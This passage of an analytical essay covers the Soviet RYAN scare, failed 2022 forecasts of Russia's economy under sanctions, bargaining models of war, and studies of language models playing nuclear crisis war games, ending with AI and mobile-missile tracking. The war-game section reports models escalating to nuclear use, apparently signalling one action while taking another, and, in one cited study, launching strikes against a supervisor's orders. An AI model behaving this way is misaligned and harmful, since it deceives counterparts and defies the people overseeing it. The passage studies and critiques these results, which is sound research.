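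Some of the Soviet response made both countries safer, for the reason McNamara gave the senators. In 1979 about a quarter of Soviet strategic forces were on highly survivable mobile platforms, and in 1990 the board expected the share to reach three-quarters by the late 1990s. A 20-minute launch time, by contrast, makes it easier to act on a false warning.

### How a model could have reassured

A model of the same balance could have calmed Soviet leaders if it had counted the Soviet weapons that would survive an attack. The board cites American simulations that tried to reproduce what Soviet planners would have seen. In these simulations, Soviet forces hit by a surprise attack could deliver only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed for their military objectives. That was a disaster for a general who had to destroy every target on his list, but it still left about 1,500 warheads,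 and no American president could have expected to gain anything from a war in which that many hit the United States and its allies.

However, the surviving warheads would have been useless without a launch order. Probably no more than three political leaders could give one, and Andropov was seriously ill. The most serious weakness may therefore have been in the chain of command, which the Soviet Union could improve with better communications and protected command posts. The model's score, which combined missiles with currency reserves, would not have revealed this weakness.

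The KGB could also have shown the Politburo a range of scores under different weights. If the scores ran from 40 to 65, members would have seen that the analysts disagreed, though they might still have prepared for the worst. The board urged American analysts to set out several explanations of Soviet behaviour and weigh each by its probability and by the harm that could follow from wrongly rejecting it. In Moscow, the same method would have given great weight to the possibility of an American attack, however unlikely, because missing one would have been so disastrous. Whether that makes a crisis safer depends on the precaution leaders choose, since they can disperse some missiles and wait for better evidence but cannot correct a mistaken first strike.

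The fear faded largely because the attack did not come. More than two years of searching for signs of it had produced nothing concrete, and several of the leaders most suspicious of the United States had died or lost their posts. By the autumn of 1984 the KGB ranked information about American technology as highly as signs of an attack. In January 1985 a senior friend in Moscow responded with what the board calls "a strong Russian expletive" when the acting head of the London station tried to discuss RYAN with him.

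## Forecasts of Russia's economy under sanctions in 2022

Western governments imposed sweeping sanctions on Russia after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Most economists expected the Russian economy to shrink by between 8 and 15 per cent that year, but it shrank by only 1 or 2 per cent. Nobody can now check the KGB's score, which used secret figures on labour and currency reserves, but these economists published their forecasts and many of their assumptions. Their mistakes give some idea of how much rivals could learn about each other's staying power from better modelling, including AI.

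### What forecasters expected

American officials said that Russia's economy could shrink by 15 per cent, but this does not appear to have been the government's own forecast. The White House's *United States and Allies and Partners Impose Additional Costs on Russia* (2022), published on 24 March, says the economy was "forecast to contract as much as 15 percent or more". The White House's *United States, G7 and EU Impose Severe and Immediate Costs on Russia* (2022), published two weeks later, attributes the forecast of a fall of "up to 15 percent" to unnamed experts. Washington wanted the sanctions to look effective, which gave it a reason to quote the gloomiest credible number. One official told reporters that the sanctions were having the impact "we warned Putin about for months", according to a transcript from The American Presidency Project.

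Forecasters without that motive were nearly as pessimistic. In January the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expected growth of 2.8 per cent, but by April it expected a fall of 8.5 per cent, according to Interfax's *IMF forecasts Russian economy will shrink 8.5% in 2022*. The World Bank's *Russian Federation*, also from April, predicted a steeper fall and 22 per cent inflation. Russian officials largely agreed. Their chief auditor warned parliament of the largest fall in GDP in 30 years, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia to See Largest GDP Collapse in 30 Years, Official Warns* (2022). The table adds forecasts from Götz's *War Economy* (2023) and the Economics Observatory's *How have the forecasts on the effect of sanctions on Russia*.

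| Forecaster | Expected fall in GDP in 2022 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 18 economists surveyed by Russia's central bank | 8% | Götz |
| IMF | 8.5% | Interfax |
| Russia's finance and economy ministries | 8–10% | The Moscow Times |
| Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies (BOFIT) | 10% | Götz |
| World Bank | 11.2% | World Bank |
| NIESR, a British research institute | 12% | Economics Observatory |
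| Experts cited by the White House | Up to 15% | White House |
| Polish Economic Institute | 15–20% | Götz |

Russia's statistics agency, Rosstat, first estimated that GDP fell by 2.1 per cent in 2022 (BOFIT, *Russia's economic contraction last year mitigated by government spending*, 2023). It later revised the fall to 1.2 per cent (Reuters, *Russian economy shrank by 1.2% in 2022, less than previously thought*, 2023), and in February 2025 to 1.4 per cent (Interfax, *Russian GDP grows 4.1% in 2024, as in 2023*, 2025), though Interfax lists this last figure as growth, evidently by mistake. The fall predicted by the IMF was about six times as large as the latest estimate, and the one predicted by the World Bank was eight times as large.

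*The Economics of Sanctions* (Itskhoki and Ribakova, 2024) points out that Russian statistics deserve great caution. But the World Bank's forecast could only have been right if Rosstat had hidden almost ten percentage points of the decline, and most economists accept that the economy stabilised.

A fall of 1.4 per cent also understates the damage, because economists had expected Russia's economy to grow. Growth was 4.2 percentage points lower than the IMF had forecast in January. It was 5.7 points lower than the pre-war forecast of 4.3 per cent used by the Economics Observatory, whose own estimate of the loss, 7 to 10 per cent, relies on earlier, larger figures for the fall. The IMF's April forecast was 11.3 points below its January forecast, so the IMF still overstated the damage by a factor of two to three.

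### Why the forecasts were wrong

Laura Solanko of the Bank of Finland was one of the forecasters who got Russia's economic performance wrong. In *Why did initial estimates get Russian economic performance so wrong?*, Solanko writes that the main reasons for the error were that oil prices were higher than forecasters had assumed, sanctions were narrower and the Russian government spent more.

Russia exported about as much oil and coal in 2022 as in 2021, at higher prices. The European Union did not ban seaborne Russian crude until 5 December, too late to have much effect that year. Götz calculates that Russia's export earnings rose by $78 billion while its spending on imports fell by $34 billion. The World Bank had also predicted a bigger surplus, but only because it expected exports to fall and imports to fall even further.

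An unexpected exemption for energy cannot explain why every forecast was too gloomy, however. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2022) was far too gloomy even though it assumed, roughly correctly, that further sanctions would spare the energy sector. The IMF's chief economist said that energy sanctions could double the forecast fall in Russia's economy to 17 per cent by 2023, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported.

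The World Bank's forecast probably underestimated how well Russia's emergency measures would work, though its economists knew about them at the time. On 28 February Russia's central bank raised its main interest rate from 9.5 to 20 per cent, and the authorities restricted transfers of money abroad. Western governments had frozen about $300 billion of the central bank's reserves, roughly half the total, so it could no longer sell them to support the rouble. But buyers of Russian energy kept paying in foreign currency, and by April markets were calm enough for the central bank to start cutting rates.

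Russia also found new routes for its trade. Solanko had expected many countries to join the sanctions, since most of the world had condemned the invasion at the United Nations. But condemning the invasion was much easier than giving up trade, and China, India and Turkey bought more from Russia or sold more to it.

The war also brought government stimulus, which Itskhoki and Ribakova put at nearly 10 per cent of GDP, though they do not say how much of it came in 2022. New tanks count as investment in national accounts, which helps explain why investment rose by 5.2 per cent when the World Bank had expected it to fall by 17 per cent. Consumer spending fell by about 2 per cent, and the motor trade shrank by 45 per cent. If a factory switches from cars to tanks, GDP may not change, but families are worse off and the army is better supplied. A GDP forecast is therefore not enough for a rival to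 judge how long Russia can fight.

Solanko argues that even good data and sophisticated modelling could not have made the forecasts precise. She is probably right about April, when European governments had not yet decided what to do about oil. The later forecasts are harder to excuse. In June, economists surveyed by Russia's central bank still expected a fall of 7.5 per cent, according to Meduza's *In the wake of a black swan* (2023), although foreign currency had been pouring in for months. In November, with most of the year over, the bank itself predicted a fall of 3.3 per cent. The forecasters had also misjudged their own uncertainty. The World Bank called the uncertainty unprecedented but thought the outcome was more likely to be worse than its forecast than better.

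### What AI could add

In February 2026, Pruet and colleagues wrote that AI had become able to forecast world events about as accurately as experts. One of the two studies they cite has a more cautious title, *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*. Even if their claim is right, expert-level accuracy would have been of limited use here, because experts' forecasts of Russia's economy in April 2022 were wrong by 7 to 10 percentage points or more. A language model given the same bank reports and newspapers would probably have made much the same mistake. Matching experts on average across many questions also doesn't show that a system can forecast the effects of a shock with no close precedent.

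AI could more plausibly have helped forecasters to change their minds sooner, by tracking tankers, payments and prices as they moved. It could also have let them work through many scenarios with little effort. Suppose an oil embargo has a 30 per cent chance of happening, and an economy will shrink by 18 per cent if it does and by 4 per cent if it does not. The average is a fall of about 8 per cent, which matches neither outcome. A leader who sees both outcomes can prepare for each of them, but may not do so after seeing only the average.

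Sanctions planners might gain more from a map of who supplies whom. Russia gets 70 to 90 per cent of its military components from the countries that imposed the sanctions, according to Itskhoki and Ribakova, and many now arrive through distributors in other countries. In 2022 and 2023 Turkey became one of the main exporters of chips to Russia, although it does not make them. Software could compare the parts found in captured weapons with customs records and company registers to find firms that began trading in those parts after the invasion. Such a search might also find cases like one Götz describes, in which Russia's Kamaz plant stopped making a truck for an air-defence system because it could no longer get fuel injectors from the German company Bosch.

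Such a map would contain many false leads. If 100 out of 10,000 trading firms were sending banned parts to Russia, a program that caught 90 per cent of the guilty firms and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the innocent ones would produce 585 names, 495 of them innocent. Investigators would still have far fewer firms to check. However, Itskhoki and Ribakova blame weak enforcement, particularly the failure to make Western companies check where their products go, so a better map would be of little use if governments did not act on it.

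A state would also find it harder to hide its weaknesses. Russia stopped publishing detailed budget and trade figures after the invasion, but its trading partners still keep records of what they sell. Pruet and colleagues consider it an open question how well AI will infer protected information from unprotected facts.

### When better models prevent a war

The information problem shows why it matters who has the better model. Suppose states A and B dispute a prize worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. If both think they have an even chance of winning, each expects to gain 40 from fighting, so both would prefer any split that gives A between 40 and 60 to war. But suppose each side's own model gives it a 65 per cent chance of winning. Each then expects to gain 55 from war and demands at least that much, so no split of the 100 can satisfy both.

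If *p*A and *p*B are each side's estimate of its own chance of winning, a peaceful split is possible only when *p*A + *p*B is at most 1.2. The extra 0.2 is the combined cost of the war divided by the value of the prize. Two slightly overconfident states can still make a deal because both want to avoid that cost.

| What the two sides believe | Least A will accept | Least B will accept | A's share in a peaceful split |
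|---|---|---|---|
| Both think the odds are even | 40 | 40 | 40–60 |
| Each gives itself a 65% chance | 55 | 55 | None |
| Both give A a 70% chance | 60 | 20 | 60–80 |
| A gives itself 65%; B thinks the odds are even | 55 | 40 | 55–60 |

A shared model can prevent a war even when it shows that one side is stronger, and even if it is wrong, as long as both sides believe it. If both sides accept a model that gives A a 70 per cent chance of winning when the odds are really even, B will concede more than it needs to, but neither side will prefer to fight.

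A better model can do harm if only one side has it. In the last row, A's model may be perfectly accurate, but it has narrowed the range of peaceful splits from 20 points to five. B does not know this and may hold out for an even split, which A will now reject. A could reveal its calculations, but B might suspect a bluff, and the details might show B how to fix its own weaknesses.

The direction of a model's bias matters too. If both governments used models that overrated A by 15 points, A would expect a 65 per cent chance of winning and B would expect 35 per cent, so they could still agree. War becomes likely when each ministry builds a model that overrates its own forces.

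Economic forecasts can cause a similar failure by misjudging the cost of a war. Suppose A and B have even odds of winning a prize worth 100, and A wrongly believes sanctions would raise B's cost of fighting from 10 to 30. A then expects B to settle for as little as 20 and offers 25. B refuses because it still expects 40 from fighting. A government that took the 15 per cent forecast literally in 2022 could have made this mistake about Russia, although the forecasts are not evidence that any did.

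Russia's own ministries also expected heavy losses that spring, but Russia kept fighting, so agreement about the economic damage was not enough to end the war. Solanko thinks economic reality has very little effect on authoritarian governments' choices. The forecasts came after the invasion had begun, so they cannot show whether an accurate and trusted forecast in January would have prevented it.

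### When the weakness is real

Pruet and colleagues point out that better understanding can embolden a state that learns it would win. It can also expose a state whose weaknesses become known. Suppose an accurate model shows both governments that B's missile factories depend on parts from A, and that B's stocks of those parts will last two years. B has an even chance of winning a war today, but only a 30 per cent chance once the parts run out. If B fights now, it expects to gain 40. If it waits, A can offer it little more than 20, because B would then expect only 20 from a war. B cannot rely on A to keep offering an even split (the commitment problem), so it has a reason to attack preventively.

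B could also stockpile parts or build its own factories, and Russia's history suggests that states do try this. According to Itskhoki and Ribakova, the first Western sanctions, in 2014, probably helped persuade Russia not to advance further into Ukraine that year, because it was not ready for tougher financial measures. Fear of those measures also led Russia to build up reserves, set up its own payment systems and prepare its central bank for a crisis before it invaded in 2022. Safer nuclear forces give a state less reason to strike first, but a state may feel freer to start a conventional war if its economy becomes harder to hurt.

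## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Nobody can check forecasts of a nuclear war between two nuclear powers against a real case, as economists could with their forecasts for Russia, because there has never been such a war. Governments instead hold war games, in which people play the leaders of rival states and explain their choices afterwards. In recent years researchers have also had language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, play the leaders. In the best-known of these studies, the models used nuclear weapons in nearly every game. The game's rules partly explain this result, but it still matters because officials are starting to use such models for analysis and advice.

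### Payne's 21 games

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, set OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash against one another. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One player led State Alpha, which had 1,944 nuclear warheads but a small army. The other led State Beta, which had 347 warheads and 140 divisions. The two states resemble the United States and the Soviet Union in about 1960.

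On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then gave a signal, which was the action it said it would take, and chose an action, which could differ from the signal. Both players moved at the same time. They chose from 30 actions that Payne adapted from the "escalation ladder" of the American strategist Herman Kahn. The models saw only verbal descriptions of the actions, but Payne gave each one a value, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for strategic nuclear war, meaning an attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Returning all forces to their pre-crisis positions scored 0, all-out conventional war 100, and a limited nuclear strike on a military target 450.

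All 21 games included nuclear signalling, such as putting weapons on alert. Twenty reached 450 or above, which Payne calls tactical nuclear use, and 16 reached 850, a threat to destroy cities. Strategic nuclear war occurred three times.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games in which it reached 450 or above | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Games in which it reached 850 or above | 64% | 29% | 36% |
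| Strategic nuclear wars it started | None | One, by choice | Two, both by accident |
| Actions that matched its signal | 72% | 50% | 75% |
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins against other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

No model ever chose any of the eight actions that conceded something, even when it was losing badly. The most accommodating action any model took was to return to pre-crisis positions, which happened 45 times, or in about 7 per cent of cases. Threats seldom led the opponent to de-escalate. It did so 25 per cent of the time after a nuclear signal, threat or strike, and 14 or 18 per cent of the time after an action at 450 or above (Payne gives both figures).

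Payne also found what he regards as deliberate deception. At low levels of violence, Claude did what it had signalled 84 per cent of the time, but at middle levels it went further than its signal in 70 per cent of cases. He told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that the models "proved very savvy" at saying one thing and doing another. The evidence is weaker than this suggests. According to his detailed description of a turn, neither player saw the other's signal until both had acted, so a false signal could only affect how the opponent read later ones. In one of his main examples, GPT-5.2 signalled several tactical strikes and chose exactly those, but a random accident built into the game escalated the attack to strategic nuclear war.

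GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. Its highest action was typically 175 on the escalation scale, the forward deployment of nuclear weapons, in games without a deadline, and 900 in games with one. In one game, two states were competing for mineral deposits, and whichever held more territory on turn 15 would win them all. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn, reasoned that it would have no later chance to recover, and ordered a limited nuclear strike.

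A deadline of this kind differs from a shortage of decision time. The model had as long to think on turn 15 as on turn 1, but once the game ended it could neither recover its losses nor suffer retaliation. A president with seven minutes to judge a warning would still face the consequences of the decision. Payne also concedes that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios, two of which told the player that its state or regime faced destruction. The minerals game had no such threat, so the deadline probably had some effect.

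### Rules that reward escalation

After each turn, territory moved towards the player who had chosen the more escalatory action, in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A player who got five points ahead won outright. The game also ended if someone surrendered, if both players chose strategic nuclear war in the same turn, or when the turns ran out, but the players could not end it with a settlement.

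Nuclear strikes reduced both sides' forces, but deaths and destroyed cities did not count against the winner. Payne's scoring leaves out most of the harm that gives real rivals a reason to settle. It also treats one side's gain as the other's loss, so a model playing to win had little reason to concede anything. Refusing to concede is roughly what a competent player would do under these rules, though Payne calls the absence of concessions "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming". GPT-5.2 showed restraint in the open-ended games and lost every one it played against another model.

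The instructions also encouraged escalation. In one scenario they told the player that whoever struck first would probably survive, and that success required "decisive nuclear action". Payne reports that models playing a rising power wrote about windows of opportunity, as theory predicts, but Claude was quoting a line in its instructions that the opportunity might not come again. Gemini claimed to use its reputation for unpredictability as a tool, but the leader of State Beta, whom it often played, was described as unpredictable. Payne replies that each model kept its own style whichever state it led. That is a good reason to think the instructions did not cause the differences between models, but they may still have contributed to the high level of escalation the models had in common.

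The accidents added to the violence because they could only escalate. On any nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the program would replace the model's choice with one that was one to three steps higher. A single step was enough to turn a nuclear threat into a nuclear strike. A post on an online forum, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, counts 46 accidents across the 21 games and points out that they caused two of the three strategic nuclear wars. Payne's totals for each model include the results of accidents.

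King's College London announced that 95 per cent of games "saw tactical nuclear use", but Payne's category covers every action from 450 upwards on the scale, including two near the top that are only threats. He says that on three occasions a state made a strategic threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If these threats came in three different games and no nuclear use followed, players still used nuclear weapons in 17 of the 21 games, or 81 per cent.

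### Older studies and newer models

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found a milder form of the same behaviour in 2024. They tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, as the leaders of invented countries. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the models chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to starting a war, over a simulated 14-day crisis. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and some used nuclear weapons in rare cases, according to Rivera's summary in Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024).

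Unlike Payne, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with people. In 2024, they gave national-security experts and language models the same crisis between the United States and China, without nuclear options. Payne summarises the result as models being "significantly more aggressive" than the experts. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues are more cautious in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), saying that the models' responses can be more aggressive and that they shift when the scenario changes. Lamparth's experiment is the best evidence that models are more warlike than people, but it tested old models in a conventional crisis. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported that Payne's models used nuclear weapons more often and earlier than humans in the same scenarios, but no humans played his scenarios.

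Later models have not clearly improved. A 2025 experiment by Xu and colleagues tested 12 of them, including OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, which reason at length before answering. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that better reasoning did not reduce the danger, and that some models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, ran the largest test of newer models and got a much calmer result. They wrote 151 nuclear-policy scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied the wording and the country the model was advising. Eight models answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, no model chose to use nuclear weapons in more than 1.9 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models made nuclear threats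 much more often, in 8 to 22 per cent of answers depending on the model.

The 95 per cent figure is a share of games and the 1.9 per cent figure is a share of single answers, which explains part of the gap between them. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two players made about 31 choices per game. If each choice carried an independent 1.9 per cent chance of nuclear use, at least one player would use a nuclear weapon in 45 per cent of games. The rest of the gap is probably because a model in Payne's games faced a rival that kept escalating, under rules that rewarded the model for escalating too, while a benchmark scenario is a single question with no score.

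The results also vary with the test, which makes it hard to attribute a consistent character to a model. Claude Sonnet 4 reached the level of nuclear use in most of Payne's games, yet its successor was among the least forceful models in the benchmark. *Managing Escalation* describes an earlier test in which models were most aggressive when playing the United States. Models in the benchmark chose nuclear options least often for the United States, at 10 per cent on average, and most often for North Korea, at 31 per cent. War on the Rocks describes a simulation in which two nuclear-armed states avoided war in the first round, and again after one received extra tactical weapons. The players set their own goals in those rounds.

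### Why the games are a poor guide to leaders

Even a fairer game would still be a study of language models. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that the purpose of a war game is to observe human judgement, including players' career habits, their private beliefs and the reasons they give afterwards. A game without people produces no such evidence. Some researchers accept this limit. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), for example, uses models to test theories of conflict but does not claim that they behave like human leaders.

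Models learn from text, and Panda and Reddie think the available text leans towards escalation. The classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, while few authors have written about how to accept a defeat or end a nuclear war after the first few strikes. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, and they voice their doubts in private meetings that don't appear in the training text. War fiction may add to this, since novels tend to favour crises that escalate. The explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by training a model on different text. It also doesn't easily explain why GPT-5.2, which was presumably trained on many of the same books, showed restraint in the open-ended games. Payne suspects the restraint came from OpenAI's later training, in which people reward answers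 they approve of.

A specialist quoted in TechSpot's *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes* suggests that models may not understand stakes as people do. Human players in a war game don't face real bombs either, but they have families and can imagine losing them. Payne raises the same possibility about models, but also suggests that people may be less restrained than they seem, since the record contains only crises that ended without nuclear use.

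The historical record is too thin to show whether models act as leaders would in a nuclear crisis. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) compares models' actions with what states did in territorial disputes involving superpowers between 1945 and 2015. This comparison can show whether a model sends troops or imposes sanctions about as often as governments have, but not whether it is right about when a desperate leader would use nuclear weapons, because no leader in the data used them. Replaying a famous crisis doesn't help much, since the model's training data probably includes how it ended.

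### When a person takes the advice

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The American commitment dates from 2022 and requires a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision, as the former White House official Pranay Vaddi recalls in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. Under such a commitment, officials can still ask a model to assess a rival or draft the options, much as the US Air Force has software write strike plans. The president would still be making the decision even if all three options came from a model that favours nuclear threats.

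An official who asks a model only once also cannot tell from its answer, however fluently argued, whether a second request would produce the opposite advice. When Jensen and colleagues put the same escalation question to a model five times, all five answers agreed in only 43 per cent of cases. In 24 per cent, the model recommended a nuclear option at least once and a non-nuclear one at least once. Asking repeatedly is an easy way to detect this inconsistency, but it will not reveal an error that the model makes every time. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent of the eight models on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

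A model's record of accurate forecasts can also mislead officials. In Payne's games, 66 per cent of Claude's forecasts were within 50 points of what the opponent did, but in 6 per cent the opponent went at least 200 points higher than Claude had forecast. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to winning on turn 11. It treated GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve, then lost when GPT-5.2 threatened its cities. An official who had watched the earlier forecasts come true would have trusted Claude most just before its worst mistake. Soviet officials' low opinion of computers partly protected them from their own computer model.

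None of these studies measured whether a model's advice changes people's decisions. The closest real case is the misplaced trust that some American staff reportedly had in Maven before the Minab strike. Over-reliance on models for nuclear advice is therefore a reasonable fear, but it has not yet been demonstrated.

Rivals who use the same model could make the same mistake at the same time. If both leaders rely on its prediction that the other side usually backs down under pressure, both will press. In Payne's games, opponents de-escalated after only 27 per cent of 285 explicit conditional threats, so both leaders would probably be wrong. Results varied across the three games in which a model played itself. Claude against Claude reached nuclear signalling or worse by turn 4 and ended on turn 7, whereas neither copy of GPT-5.2 went beyond signalling in 40 turns. One game per model is weak evidence,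 but it suggests that the choice of model may matter more than the fact that both sides share it.

A forecast that both sides believe can also prevent war, as in the earlier bargaining examples, but two governments using the same language model may still get different forecasts. The benchmark answers changed with the country the model was advising, so each government might get answers that suit its own position. Two rivals would be more reassured if they jointly asked the model one neutral question, though neither is likely to reveal the secrets needed for a useful answer.

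### What the tools could add

Leo Keay, in RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, thinks critics judge these tools by the wrong standard. He uses them to explore how a crisis could unfold rather than to predict a war, running a scenario such as a 2030 war over Taiwan hundreds of times under different conditions. In his simulations, states that used nuclear weapons first tended to do so when they were about to lose a regional war, not when their survival was in doubt, and the strikes usually stayed limited. If he is right, planners who assume that a rival would use nuclear weapons only to save itself from collapse should reconsider.

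Keay says his exercises with human players pointed to the same conclusion, but he gives no figures. He also supplied the model with findings from war games, so its agreement with those findings is not independent confirmation.

Geist, Goldfeld and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, built a prototype with a narrower purpose, which is to flag strategies that are riskier than they look because someone might misperceive them or act irrationally. *The RAND Ontological Model for Assessing Nuclear Crisis Escalation Risk (ROMANCER)* does this by simulating the people and organisations that make decisions in a crisis. It is not designed to find good strategies. This limit is sensible, because a mistaken recommendation to strike could do far more harm than a false warning, which would take up some of the analysts' time.

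Panda and Reddie would keep people as the players and use models to write scenarios, suggest how an adversary might respond, and search the notes afterwards for moments when players' reasons did not match their decisions. *Artificial Intelligence for Wargaming and Modeling* (2022) had already proposed, before the present models existed, that AI should help players see a crisis as a confused adversary might.

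The most direct evidence that models can widen a leader's options comes from a small check inside the benchmark. Jensen and colleagues repeated some questions with "None of the above" as an extra choice and asked what the model would recommend instead. Models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation and 14 of 24 about arms control. All 14 arms control answers proposed cooperating on certain conditions, while the original options were only to cooperate or refuse. Most of the 40 alternatives were close to an option already on the list, so the gain in originality was modest. An experienced diplomat would also have thought of conditional cooperation, but a tired official given only two options might not. Researchers could test whether models help by giving one to half of the officials in a war game, then comparing how many options each half considered and counting how often the model's advice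 led someone to drop a good one.

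## Whether AI could make land-based missiles vulnerable to a disarming strike

Nuclear powers protect their land-based missiles by burying them in silos, which are launch tubes reinforced to withstand a near miss, or by putting them on launchers that move and hide. A disarming strike would have to defeat both protections at once. Some analysts think better sensors and computers have already made such a strike easier, and in 2026 a few argued that AI could make one feasible for a leading state by the mid-2030s. Critics reply that cheap countermeasures and the attacker's doubts will keep enough missiles safe to deter an attack.

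### Silos and accuracy

Five years before ChatGPT appeared, Lieber and Press (2017) argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* that technology was undermining states' ability to hide and protect their nuclear arsenals. "Counterforce" means attacking an enemy's forces, here its nuclear weapons, instead of its cities. By then, they had been challenging established beliefs about nuclear deterrence for more than a decade (Ludvik 2017, *Article Review 88*).

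Their clearest evidence concerns silos. In 1985 a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo, according to the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, which summarises the article. By 2017 the chance was about 90 per cent. An attacker would have needed 32 warheads at the old accuracy for a 95 per cent chance of destroying one silo, whereas two at the new accuracy give a 99 per cent chance, provided that they fail independently of each other.

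This improvement came from better missile guidance and more precise submarine navigation. AI can add little, because the attacker already knows where the silos are and has weapons that can destroy them. A state that relies on silos therefore depends on having many of them or on firing its missiles before the attack lands.

Lieber and Press are more tentative about mobile launchers. They say that finding them remains a major challenge, but that better radar satellites, drones and data processing are making them harder to hide. They expect the most powerful countries to keep forces that can survive, and weaker countries with small arsenals to struggle. Their view is consistent with the war in Iran, where a fifth of the launchers were still usable after five weeks, even by the attackers' most favourable count.

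### Keeping track of a truck

Radar satellites can detect a mobile launcher, which is a very large truck, at night and through cloud, but following it is harder. If a launcher drives at 40 kilometres an hour and a satellite passes over every 30 minutes, by the second pass the launcher could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of where it was, an area of about 1,250 square kilometres. If a satellite passes every three minutes, the area shrinks to about 13 square kilometres. AI could help by finding the launcher in each image and matching it to the launcher in the previous one, which is far too much work for human analysts when thousands of other vehicles are on the road.

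*How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, RAND, 2018) describes a US research project from the late 1980s, the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment, that tried to use AI to turn reconnaissance data into plans for bombers to attack Soviet mobile missiles. The technology wasn't good enough then, but Geist and Lohn think later advances could make such tools practical.

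Geist and Lohn also point out that even an attacker who knows exactly where a launcher is must allow for the distance it can drive while a weapon is on its way, a limit that image recognition cannot remove. In RAND's model, destroying one launcher takes three to five submarine-launched warheads with a flight time of ten minutes, so destroying 100 launchers would take 300 to 500. An attack from nearby would need fewer warheads, but the defender would probably see the weapons gathering on its borders and be alarmed. Geist and Lohn suggest that rivals could agree to keep such weapons a certain distance away, and that inspectors could verify this more easily than any limit on software.

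Geist and Lohn's report draws on three workshops that RAND held in 2017 with specialists in AI and nuclear security. One group, mostly nuclear specialists, concluded that AI could let a state track and target its rival's launchers. Another, which included a prominent expert on machine-generated fakes, thought defenders could always fool the software. Geist and Lohn do not settle the dispute, but they argue that AI could be destabilising even if it works "just well enough to feed uncertainty".

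In his 2021 MIT doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek*, MacDonald tested satellite tracking in more detail. He simulated constellations of radar satellites passing over moving launchers, then calculated how much ground an attacker would have to bombard given the uncertainty about each launcher's position. Tracking required at least 50 satellites and a few hundred billion dollars in total. He judged that such a system was unlikely to threaten the survival of mobile missiles, because the defender could defeat it with countermeasures that were cheap or already available.

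In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li Bin of Tsinghua University in Beijing reached a similar but less reassuring conclusion about China's DF-31 missiles. He doubted that an American space radar could follow them continuously if China took fairly simple precautions, but he thought their survival was not guaranteed because the United States had so many warheads to use against them.

### Why 95 per cent is not enough

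An attacker who expected to destroy 95 per cent of a rival's launchers would still expect to face retaliation. If the rival has 100 launchers and the attacker destroys each independently with probability *p*, the chance that none survives is *p*¹⁰⁰.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors out of 100 | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
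| 99.3% | 0.7 | 50% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

The attacker has to be right about each launcher more than 99 times out of 100 to have an even chance of destroying all 100. Larger arsenals make this harder. With 400 launchers, the chance of destroying them all in the last row falls from 90 per cent to 67 per cent. This is the main reason Lieber and Press oppose further cuts to the American arsenal.

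The table assumes that the attacker's chance of destroying each launcher is independent of what happens to the others. In practice, one system would probably track them all. Suppose that system works perfectly 95 per cent of the time and the defender fools it completely the other 5 per cent. Each launcher still has a 95 per cent chance of being destroyed, and an average of five still survive. But the chance of destroying every launcher rises from 0.6 per cent to 95 per cent, and the chance of destroying none rises from almost zero to 5 per cent.

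Independence can also fail in the other direction, with each success making the next less likely. This would happen if the first explosions alerted crews at other bases, who then fired their missiles or drove their launchers away. An attacker with only enough weapons for 95 of 100 launchers could destroy up to 95 per cent of them, but would have no chance of destroying all 100.

An attacker would have to worry about a shared flaw that earlier successes have hidden. Suppose the software is 99.9 per cent reliable against every trick its makers know, but there is a one-in-ten chance that the defender has a new trick that would save at least one launcher. That possibility lowers the chance of destroying every launcher from 90 to 81 per cent, and even perfect performance against the known tricks could not raise it above 90.

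### The case for the mid-2030s

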